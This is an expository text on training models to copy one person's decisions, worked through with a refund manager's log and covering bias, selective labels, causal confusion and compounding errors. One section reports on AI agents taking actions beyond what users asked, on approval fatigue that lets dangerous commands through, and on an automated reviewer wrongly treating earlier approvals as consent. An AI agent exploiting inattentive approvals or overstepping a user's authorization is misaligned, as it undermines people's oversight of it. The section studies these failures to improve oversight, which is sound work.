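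Learning from several people can remove errors that are systematic for each of them. Suppose three managers each understand one kind of product and rule at random on the others. On a grinder, the electronics manager gives the right ruling and the other two pick from four options at random, so the right ruling has probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 and each wrong one has 1/6. A model trained on all three managers' rulings and sampled at low temperature picks the most probable ruling, so it is right on every product. A model trained only on the electronics manager's rulings gives all four options equal probability on a wine glass.

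Zhang and colleagues tested this by training chess models on games by players rated below a set limit. At a temperature near zero, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably ones where players often blunder but in different ways. The model with a limit of 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, and that a player rated 1000 resembles a careless player rated 1500, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. All of these models learned from many players, so the results don't show how much a copy of one player would improve on that player.

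Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used simulated experts and thousands of invented facts, which let them control which facts each expert got wrong. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did little better than a single expert.

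Real people often share misconceptions, and then the majority is wrong. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do well if people speak more often about what they know. Suppose the other two managers wrongly believe that late claims about grinders are fraudulent. If all three handle equal numbers of grinder requests, the wrong ruling has a probability of 2/3, and a low-temperature model always makes it. If the shop sends 60% of grinder requests to the electronics manager, the right ruling becomes the most likely. The kitchen shop has only one manager, so its copy can't benefit from this.

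### When inconsistency is information

Variation that the model can't explain, which we have so far treated as noise, may reflect information missing from the log. Suppose the log contains ten requests that look identical, and the manager refused eight and approved two. If she approved those two because the customers phoned and gave convincing explanations, she was not being inconsistent. A copy that always picks the most likely decision would refuse all ten, including the two she had good reason to approve.

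The studies of judgmental bootstrapping give little guidance on how often this happens, because the people in them usually had no information that the model lacked. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the test scores that went into the equations that modeled them, and most of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann combined used written profiles.

Bail judges are a better test because they see the defendant in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others trained a model to predict New York judges' release decisions from the case file. Following the predicted decisions would have given better results than the judges' actual decisions. If the judges had departed from the predictions because they noticed something important in the courtroom, the model should have done worse than they did. The researchers concluded that whatever moved the judges away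 from the predictions, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise.

This is good evidence that private information doesn't always help, but it doesn't transfer directly to a copy of one judge, because a model of many judges also averages out the differences between them. Rambachan and Ludwig found that some judges underreact to differences in risk, and a copy of one of those judges would underreact too.

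The shop could look for private information in a similar way. It could check how often the returned goods were faulty when the manager approved a request that the model had given only a 20% chance of approval. If she approved these requests on a whim, we would expect a lower fault rate than among requests with a high predicted chance of approval. If the rate is just as high, she probably knew something that wasn't in the log. The shop could also show her an old request again with everything she knew at the time, including the phone call. If she makes the same decision each time, the variation in the log wasn't noise.

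### A copy of a prejudiced panel

In the 1970s, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He wanted to save work, and the school also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff selected candidates. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, he analyzed how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a "90-95% correlation" with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

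The panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. Application forms didn't record race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview because of their sex or origin.

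The editorial stresses that the program added no prejudice of its own and only passed on the selectors' existing prejudice. Its 90–95% correlation with the panel therefore didn't show that the program was fair, since a perfect correlation would have meant reproducing the panel's prejudice completely. (Nor does that figure mean that the program and the panel agreed on 90–95% of applicants.) St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, so copying another school's panel might have done more harm.

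The St George's program copied a panel rather than one person, and its rules were written by hand rather than learned. Neither difference makes a copy of an individual safer. Colleagues who don't share a panel member's prejudice may dilute it, but a copy of one person learns only from that person's decisions. Hand-written rules are easier to inspect than a network's weights, yet many of the staff at St George's didn't know what the program contained.

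Making a prejudiced process more consistent can cause further harm. Before the program, an applicant with a foreign name might have got through because a selector was tired or generous. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) describes a related effect in simulated patrol officers, who decided whether to detain people after taking advice that could be biased, noisy or both. When the advice was strongly biased toward detention, adding noise to it reduced the number of innocent people detained. Without noise, such advice led nearly every officer to detain, so random variation mostly changed decisions to release. This result follows from the formulas chosen for the simulation and isn't evidence about real officers, but it shows that removing noise isn't automatically an improvement when the bias stays.

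### Quick decisions and considered ones

If a person is more biased when deciding quickly, the copy's biases will depend on which decisions it learned from. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from psychological research showing that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones and can lead to behavior people don't consciously want. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions should therefore pick up more prejudice than one that learns from slow decisions.

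Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed with its "People You May Know" list in the United States and India. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but choose friends from the list more deliberately. The News Feed algorithm was biased against people outside the user's own group. For example, it was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions.

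The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that speed was the cause. In 2025, Agan and colleagues registered an online experiment to test the idea directly. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute adds that we can't know for certain what someone truly wants, and that the researchers use considered choices as a stand-in. We would have to make the same assumption about the manager's quiet days, since her choices alone can't show which of them are errors.

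If we do make it, the shop can remove some bias by choosing which rulings to train on. For example, she wrongly refuses 60% of late requests about goods that arrived broken. Suppose 40% of these requests reach her on busy afternoons, when she refuses 90% of them, and the rest reach her at quiet times, when she refuses 40%. The shop could train three copies, each of which chooses the most likely decision.

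| Copy | What it does | Agreement with her rulings | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all rulings, without the time of day | Always refuses | 60% | 0% |
| Trained on all rulings, with the time of day | Refuses on busy afternoons, approves otherwise | 72% | 60% |
| Trained only on rulings from quiet times | Always approves | 40% | 100% |

Telling the model the time of day helps it predict the manager's decisions, but it also makes the system copy the strictness that tiredness causes in her on busy afternoons. The copy that makes no mistakes agrees with her least often. A shop that chose among the three copies by how often they matched the log would choose the one that uses the time of day, and customers with broken goods would still be treated more strictly on busy afternoons than in the morning.

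## How does the way decisions were recorded change what is learned?

In the last example, the shop changed what its copy learned by training it only on rulings from quiet times. Office routines also filter what a copy can learn from, long before anyone thinks of training one. They determine which requests reach the manager, what she sees on her screen and what the software saves afterwards. We call these rules and circumstances the *logging regime*. Two managers with identical judgment can leave very different logs if their offices work differently, and copies trained on those logs will differ too.

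### Which cases reach the manager

Front-line staff decide 900 of every 1,000 refund requests and refuse 45 of those. They pass the 100 they find hardest to the manager, who refuses 60. The refusal rate in her log is therefore 60%, while the rate for the whole office is 10.5% (105 in 1,000).

A copy trained on the manager's log might do well on the requests that staff send to her, but it could refuse far too many if the shop used it for every request. Suppose staff receive 100 requests about scratched pans bought within the last 30 days. They approve 95 and send her the other five because the scratches look like knife marks, and she refuses four. If nobody records the knife marks, the log shows that she refuses 80% of requests about recently bought, scratched pans. A copy would then refuse nearly all 100 requests, although she would probably refuse about four.

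The log contains evidence about π(d | x, passed up), while the shop wants π(d | x). The two are equal if staff choose what to pass up using only facts that the log records. A rule such as "pass up everything over €100" would leave the copy with no examples of cheaper goods, but wouldn't distort what it learns about more expensive ones.

The office's 10.5% isn't the manager's refusal rate either, because staff made most of those decisions. If she had decided all 1,000 requests, she could have refused anywhere from 6%, if she approved everything that staff settled, to 96%, if she refused all of it. Both extremes are implausible, but her log can't narrow the range.

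Researchers select cases too. For BehaviorBench, the prediction-market test described earlier, Yang and colleagues started with 31,319 wallets that had traded in at least ten markets. They removed wallets with sparse histories, sudden bursts of activity or extremely long sequences of trades, then sampled 2,000 from the rest. Their accuracy figures therefore come from fairly steady traders and may not apply to someone who bets heavily twice a year.

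The shop could use the copy only for requests that staff would have sent her anyway. To use the copy more widely, the shop needs her rulings on some routine requests. Suppose staff send her a random 90 of the 900 routine requests, and she refuses six. Each of these rulings stands for ten, so she would refuse about 60 of the 900. Adding her 60 refusals of hard requests gives 120 in 1,000, or 12%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Training can use the same weights, counting each sampled ruling ten times.

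### What the manager saw and the log lacks

Suppose the manager refunds broken goods when the courier admits fault by phone, and one courier admits fault more readily than the others. The log names the courier but leaves out the calls. A model trained on this log to copy the manager will learn to favor customers whose parcels came with that courier, and its predictions will get worse if the courier changes how readily it admits fault.

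Relying on something that accompanies a decision instead of causing it is called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two models learn to drive from recordings of a person. The first model's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second model's input shows only the road. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians. The second model drives well despite having less information.

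A refund log can include effects of the manager's decisions as well as the facts behind them. Suppose the software creates a return label whenever the manager approves a refund, and the log records whether a label exists. A model trained to copy the manager could predict every ruling from that column, even on entries held back for testing. But no new request has a label yet, so the model would refuse them all.

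Driving models have made this kind of error. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a model that was given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The model given the path predicted held-out driving better, but when it drove, it covered only about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model. In their own test on Pong, a model given the player's previous move also predicted held-out play better but scored worse when it played.

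At a refund desk, similar complaints often arrive together, perhaps because one delivery of kettles was faulty. The manager's last ruling then helps predict her next one. If the copy learns to repeat the last ruling, one mistaken refusal can start a run of them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this the copycat problem and describes causal confusion as a "standing hazard" of imitation. It reports that each instance has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert while the system runs, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

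De Haan and colleagues reduce the number of questions by asking only about cases that distinguish between explanations. They train one network to imitate the expert under every possible guess about which inputs matter. With ten columns in the log, there are 1,024 guesses, since each column either matters or doesn't. The method then looks for situations where the guesses lead to the most disagreement and asks the expert to decide those. For example, it might ask the manager about a leaking kettle with no return label. If she approves the refund, she probably doesn't rely on the label. In their experiments, this took orders of magnitude fewer questions than the usual method of asking the expert.

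Recording what the person looked at also helps. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of people's gaze to train models to rely on what those people paid attention to. The refund software could save which photos and messages the manager opened, since a photo she never opened can't have influenced her.

Behavioral cloning can sometimes match the expert's performance even when the record is missing information. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) develop a complete condition for when it can, which applies to a diagram of what influences what. A log alone generally can't determine that diagram, so someone who knows the manager's work would have to help draw it.

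### When a copy treats its own actions as evidence

When a decision takes several steps, a model that copies someone may misread its own earlier steps as that person's. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. From records of these choices, the model correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the chance is one half.

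Refund decisions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of the claims about cracked grinders are genuine, and the manager phones the courier to find out which. She sends a first reply and decides on the refund later. Her first reply contains an apology in 90% of genuine cases and 10% of false ones. The log contains the replies but not the calls. After one of her apologies, the probability that the claim is genuine is

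P(genuine | she apologized) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A copy that hasn't phoned the courier apologizes to half the customers at random, so its apology isn't evidence about whether a claim is genuine, and the probability stays at 50%. If the copy reads its own apology as though the manager had written it, it will raise that probability to 90% and pay. It will also refuse most of the other customers, because it will mistake the lack of an apology for evidence against their claims.

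Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the system's own actions as *interventions*. In the example, the system would learn only from what follows the apology, such as the customer's answer, and not from the apology itself. They illustrate the difference with five simulated slot machines and an expert who picks the best one 60% of the time. In three runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the best machine once and on a worse one twice. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

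A larger log wouldn't correct the error, because once the copy's first reply differs from the manager's, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer shows what she would do next. During training, the copy has to write the first reply, and the manager then has to say how she would continue from there. The problem is smaller when later evidence is clear, such as a customer's photo of a crushed parcel. It mostly affects systems that learn by predicting records, because reinforcement learning already treats a system's actions as its own choices.

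### Which outcomes the shop gets to see

A copy can learn to imitate the manager without knowing any outcomes, but the shop needs outcomes to judge whether the copy or the manager decides well. In many logs, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Lakkaraju and others named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions like those of the New York judges discussed earlier.

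The kitchen shop learns whether goods were faulty only when customers send them back, which they do only if the manager approves the claim. Suppose she approves 40 of 100 late claims, and 36 of the 40 turn out to be genuine. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate that 90% of late claims are genuine and might approve them all. But she refused the other 60, perhaps for good reasons. If 20 of those were genuine, the true figure is 56%. The data alone are consistent with anything from 36% to 96%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is worse when the person deciding saw information that the model doesn't have, for example if the manager had spoken to the courier.

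Models that perform comparably on cases with known outcomes can also make drastically different predictions for the rest. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found this in predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where doctors' treatment decisions affect which recoveries anyone can observe.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that repeated retraining can make things worse. In lending terms, there are two groups of applicants, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%, and everyone would repay. The lender's model has a single setting, which raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount. If the setting starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the small group, sees that all of them repay, and retrains the model, which moves the setting to its maximum. If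 the lender could see everyone's outcome, it would choose zero and accept everyone. A more flexible model could score the groups separately, but it would still have no evidence about the people the lender rejects.

One remedy is to include the rejected applicants in training and, for each one, assume a nearly worst-case error within a plausible range for their chance of repaying. In a simulated lending system, this performed almost as well as training with all outcomes visible. The guarantee depends on the range being correct, and a range wide enough to be always correct, such as 0% to 100%, is not very useful.

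The shop could instead obtain some of the missing outcomes by paying the postage for a few refused customers to return their goods, and inspecting them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives a rule for choosing which cases to reveal when estimating the risk of large losses. The rule ranks cases by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. Where nobody can recover the outcome, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, and evaluates those cases separately from the ones with known outcomes. But if the manager supplied the guesses for her own refusals, she might repeat the misjudgment that led her to refuse.

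### What was on the screen

A choice shows what someone prefers only among the options they had. In the refund log, the manager gives store credit for 10% of requests like entry 412. Suppose the software offered her that option for only half of those requests. She then gives credit 20% of the time when it is available, but a copy that doesn't know which options she had would give it only 10% of the time. The shop can fix this by saving the list of options with each decision and training the copy to choose among them.

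Suggestions have a less obvious effect, because all the options remain available. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), five people labelled each quote from community conversations about COVID-19 vaccines and health, with or without seeing labels suggested by GPT-4. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81–87% when they could, depending on how the screen displayed them. When the software highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five agreed on 38% of them, up from 8%.

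People who saw suggestions took no less time than those who didn't, and they failed about as many questions that checked whether they understood the task, so they weren't simply clicking through. They may have found the suggestions reasonable, since the task had several defensible answers. These were online workers with no stake in the conversations, and an experienced manager might resist suggestions more.

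The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels people chose on their own and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its text suggestions. If a refund system proposes rulings and the shop then tests it against the manager's final decisions, the test will be biased in the system's favor in the same way.

### Approvals that nobody read

Suppose an assistant proposes 100 refund decisions. The manager reads 40 of them, approving 36 and rejecting four, and approves the other 60 without reading them. The log shows 96% approval, but she approved only 90% of the proposals she read.

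More generally, if she reads a share r of proposals and rejects a share q of those she reads, the approval rate is 1 − rq. An approval rate of 96% fits a manager who reads 40% of proposals and rejects 10% of those, one who reads everything and rejects 4%, or one who reads 10% and rejects 40%. Approvals and rejections alone can't distinguish these cases. If she reads mainly the proposals that look risky, even the 90% approval rate among those she reads doesn't apply to the ones she skips.

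Recent data suggest that unread approvals are common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people weren't reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

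Anthropic also tested attention directly by replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

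We can use these numbers to estimate how much an approval reveals. People approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and, if nearly all everyday commands are safe, about 97% of safe ones. An approval is only 1.12 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one, while a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a safe one. These ratios are rough because the two approval rates come from different people, but refusals are clearly much better evidence than approvals.

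For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadlines, so a system shouldn't treat it as a wish to have the same decision made automatically. Refusals can also be ambiguous. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object to that one command or to any approach that needs the password.

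Approval of a command is poor evidence that the person wanted its result if the prompt didn't show what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make their recorded decisions reflect what they want. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action let about 40% of the seven through. Those who first wrote rules for what to allow, block or ask about saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but about 60% of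 the seven went through, mostly with their approval. Some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. Still, the same actions went through about 20 percentage points more often when people wrote rules first, so a model trained on the logs to copy a person's judgment would learn different apparent preferences from similar people.

People may also supervise in ways that an approval log doesn't record. New Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run without approving individual actions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A log that records approvals but not interruptions would make experienced users look more permissive than they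 are.

Existing software can mistake approval of one action for consent to another. Claude Code's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved something similar before.

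### When the copy's decisions enter the log

Suppose the manager decides 100 requests like entry 412 in the first year and refuses 70. The copy then takes over these requests, and the shop later retrains it on the whole log. Because the copy always makes the most likely decision, it refuses all 100 requests in the second year. The combined log then shows 85% refusals, and 90% after a third year.

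| Log used for training | Refusals | Refusal probability the copy learns | Manager's own refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, all by the manager | 70 of 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Years 1 and 2 | 170 of 200 | 85% | 70% |
| Years 1 to 3 | 270 of 300 | 90% | 70% |

The copy becomes more confident each year without learning anything new about the manager. Suppose that after the second year, the shop tells the copy to ask her whenever its confidence is below 80%. It is now 85% confident, so it won't ask her about any of these requests. Under the same rule a year earlier, it would have asked her about all of them. A copy that sampled its decisions would keep the refusal rate near 70% on average, but any chance error in the early log would remain in later training. Ortega and colleagues warn of the same loop in language models, which will only confirm their own biases if they learn from text they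 generated.

The log also becomes slower to reflect changes in what the manager wants. If she learns in the third year that a supplier's grinders crack easily and would now approve most of these claims, the copy's 200 refusals won't show it. Customers may also mention damaged boxes more often once they notice that the copy tends to approve claims that do.

BehaviorBench had a similar problem because public trading records don't show whether a person or a program made a trade. Yang and colleagues ended their data in December 2025, before a jump in trading that looked partly automated. They say they chose the cutoff to keep the data comparable over time, and don't claim that later trades are invalid. A date can't separate people from programs, so the cutoff also drops later trades by people and keeps any earlier trades by programs.

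The shop can do better by recording who made each decision, so that it can train the copy only on the manager's own rulings. But if the copy handles the easy requests, more and more of her new rulings will be on hard ones, as happened when staff settled 90% of requests. So the shop would still need to send her some requests that the copy could have decided.

### A better log

Most of the missing information is cheap to save when the manager decides and difficult to recover later.

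| What the shop could do | What it would learn |
|---|---|
| Save how the request reached her | Whether her rulings cover all requests or only hard ones |
| Save the options shown, including any preselected one | What she could have chosen instead |
| Save which photos and messages she opened, and note phone calls | What could have influenced her |
| Save who proposed the decision and who made it | Which rulings are her own |
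| Save how long the request was open | Which approvals were too fast for her to have read it |
| Send her a random sample of routine requests | What she would do with requests that staff or the copy settle |
| Show her some old requests again | How consistent she is |

How long a request stays open is only a rough guide to her attention, since she may be answering the phone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also tracking how acceptance rates change with fatigue and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

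The log should also separate a ruling on one request from a rule for the future. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes memory records for an AI assistant that label each event as a one-off choice or an explicit preference. Only an explicit preference can count as lasting, and then only for the original task. Under that system, the refusal of the grinder in entry 412 would not become a standing instruction to refuse late claims unless the manager said so.

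The shop could measure the effect of the copy's proposals by hiding them on a random half of requests. If the manager approves 90% of refunds when she decides alone and 96% of similar ones when the copy proposes approval, the proposals are changing her decisions. About 280 requests of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. The decisions she makes without seeing a proposal are also the best ones for training and testing the copy.

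Repeated requests should include everything she knew the first time, but not her earlier ruling or the copy's proposal. If she gives the same ruling on 80 of 100 repeated requests, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

The shop could estimate how many proposals she reads by borrowing Anthropic's method. The system would occasionally propose something clearly wrong, such as refunding €1,800 for a €180 grinder, and would cancel the refund if she approved it. If she caught 40% of these, she would probably be reading about 40% of proposals, and a log with 96% approvals would mean that she rejects about a tenth of what she reads. The shop should tell her about these tests. She would probably read more carefully for the first few weeks, so the early results would overestimate how much she usually reads.

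## What happens in situations the log does not cover?

Even a well-kept log contains only requests that arrived while the manager made the decisions, and her decisions influenced which requests arrived. If she usually catches false claims, people may stop making them, leaving few in the log. Once a copy takes over, its mistakes can attract requests unlike any she has decided.

Suppose the manager would have refused a claim with a forged photo, but the copy approves it. The customer writes on a forum that the shop pays anyone who sends a picture, and more forged photos arrive. The log has no examples of her refusing such claims, so the copy approves these too, and more people from the forum send them.

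### How small errors add up

Let ε be the copy's error rate on the kind of requests that arrive when the manager makes the decisions, and T the number of decisions the copy makes. If mistakes did not affect later requests, we would expect the copy to make Tε mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the expected number of mistakes can instead grow with the square of T.

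Until its first mistake, the copy has decided everything as the manager would have, so it faces the requests she would have faced. If its error rate on those is ε at every step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, every decision from then on is wrong, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Adding up the possibilities gives at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

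This is on the order of ε times T squared. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

| Decisions | If mistakes don't affect later requests | If everything after the first mistake is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the number of decisions nearly quadruples the figures in the last column. A real shop would probably do better, because most customers don't read the forum and someone would eventually notice the payments.

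*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the quadratic bound is tight, but that the total harm is lower when mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most harm one mistake can do if the manager takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra harm is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. But here ε has to be the copy's error rate on the requests that its own decisions lead to, and the original log doesn't contain those.

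### Labelling the situations the copy reaches

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. At the refund desk it would work like this:

1. Train a copy on the manager's log.
2. Let the copy decide requests for a while, and save every request it receives.
3. Ask the manager what she would have decided on each of them.
4. Add her answers to the log and train a new copy on all of it.
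5. Repeat, then keep the version that does best in validation.

After the first round, the log includes forged photos and the manager's refusals, so the next copy can learn to refuse them. In early rounds, she can also make some decisions herself, because a poor copy may reach situations that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

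DAgger is more expensive at a refund desk than in a video game. The manager has to label many requests, and the copy's mistakes cost the shop money. The shop can't avoid these losses by running the copy without carrying out its decisions, because more forged photos arrive only after the shop has paid a refund on one. It could limit the losses by starting with cheap goods.

### When is plain cloning enough?

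*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with log loss, the training objective described earlier, can avoid quadratic growth without asking the person anything. This weakens a long-standing argument for methods like DAgger, which was based on the quadratic bound.

Their proof considers whole sequences of decisions. Suppose the manager always decides the same way in the same situation. The copy and the manager then follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is deciding. The expected loss is at most this probability times R, the most that one sequence can lose. Log-loss training reduces the probability as the number of recorded sequences, n, grows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

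expected loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The length of a sequence matters only through R. If each decision can cost up to one unit, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. If only the final result counts, it doesn't grow at all.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. If the copy has a 1% chance of disagreeing with the manager anywhere in a sequence, its error rate per decision, ε, is about 0.01/T. Putting this into εT² gives 0.01T, which is linear in T.

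Foster and colleagues' result requires that the model can represent the person's policy and that it uses the same weights at every step. The linear growth also requires that the person decides consistently. If the person's decisions vary at random, the number of sequences needed can again grow with the square of their length. Foster and colleagues also show that, under these assumptions, asking the person during training gives no general improvement over cloning.

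The refund desk meets these conditions poorly. The manager rules differently on requests that look identical, and the log omits phone calls that influenced her. Also, if one lenient ruling can change which claims arrive for months, her 1,000 rulings are closer to one long sequence than to 1,000 short ones. In that case n is close to 1, and dividing the bound by n barely tightens it.

### What newer theory adds

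Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that can't represent the person's policy exactly. Even if one of the available models is very close to that policy, log-loss training can choose one whose error grows with the length of the sequence. They prove that every objective that sums a loss over the steps has this problem, including those used in online methods such as DAgger. Another estimator avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

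Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) support the same conclusion. When the model couldn't represent the expert's policy, errors grew strongly with length under cloning and less under DAgger. Earlier experiments with suitable models had found little growth, so the paper suggests that a poor fit between model and expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

Noise in the person's decisions can be an even bigger problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a copy with what the expert would do without random slips, and proves that the number of recordings cloning needs grows exponentially with their length in the worst case. Suppose the manager slips on 10% of decisions, and each slip leads to a situation that teaches the copy nothing useful. Only about 0.5% of 50-step recordings would be free of slips, and about 0.003% of 100-step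 recordings. A copy that acts without slips can reach the later steps and ask her there, so the number of rounds of acting and asking it needs grows only polynomially, roughly with the square of the length. This removes the noise but not any bias in her judgment, because the answers still come from her.

The cost of asking also depends on whether we count whole sequences, as Foster and colleagues do, or single decisions, as Li and Zhang (2024) do in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. For a consistent expert whom the model can represent, Li and Zhang show that asking has the better guarantee if an answer costs much less than R/u times as much as a logged decision, where R is the most a sequence can lose and u is the most it can cost to repair one mistake. If R is €2,000 and u is €100, an answer should cost well under 20 times as much as a logged decision. On several simulated robot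 tasks, their method did as well as cloning or better while using half as many labels. A second version starts with an existing log and adds answers to new questions, as the kitchen shop would.

For robots that control continuous movements, errors can grow exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this. Choosing among four rulings is less prone to this kind of error growth.

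### When the world changes

New situations also arise without any mistake by the copy. Suppose the shop starts selling air fryers. The copy will treat complaints about them like the most similar complaints in the log, perhaps those about kettles. That may work for a cracked housing, but not for a smell that disappears after the third use.

A new kind of fraud can be worse, because it can make old evidence misleading. In the log, a clear photo of a broken grinder usually led to a refund. If customers start sending AI-generated pictures of damage, the copy will approve the most convincing ones. The manager would soon stop trusting photos, though her aims would be the same. A system that had inferred those aims could use new evidence about how often photos are genuine, while a copy would need new rulings from her.

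### When the person changes

The manager may also change her mind about what customers deserve, and then some of her old rulings are wrong by her new standards. The simplest response is to give recent rulings more weight. With a half-life of six months, for example, a ruling counts half as much as one made six months later.

Suppose 100 late claims arrive evenly over two years. The manager refuses 80% of them for the first 18 months and 40% after that.

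| Training data | Refusal rate the copy learns | Equivalent number of equally weighted rulings |
|---|---|---|
| All rulings, equal weight | 70% | 100 |
| Half-life of six months | 59% | 64 |
| Half-life of three months | 50% | 36 |
| Last six months only | 40% | 25 |

Only the last row gives her current rate, but it is based on 25 rulings, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. A copy that always makes the most likely decision would still refuse every late claim under the first two methods. Discounting the whole log also throws away useful evidence on subjects where she hasn't changed, so the shop might discount only the late claims.

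Whether older decisions improve predictions depends on what we want to predict. For the prediction-market traders described earlier, more history kept improving predictions of individual trades, but Yang and colleagues found that very long histories worsened predictions of how heavily a trader would commit to one side.

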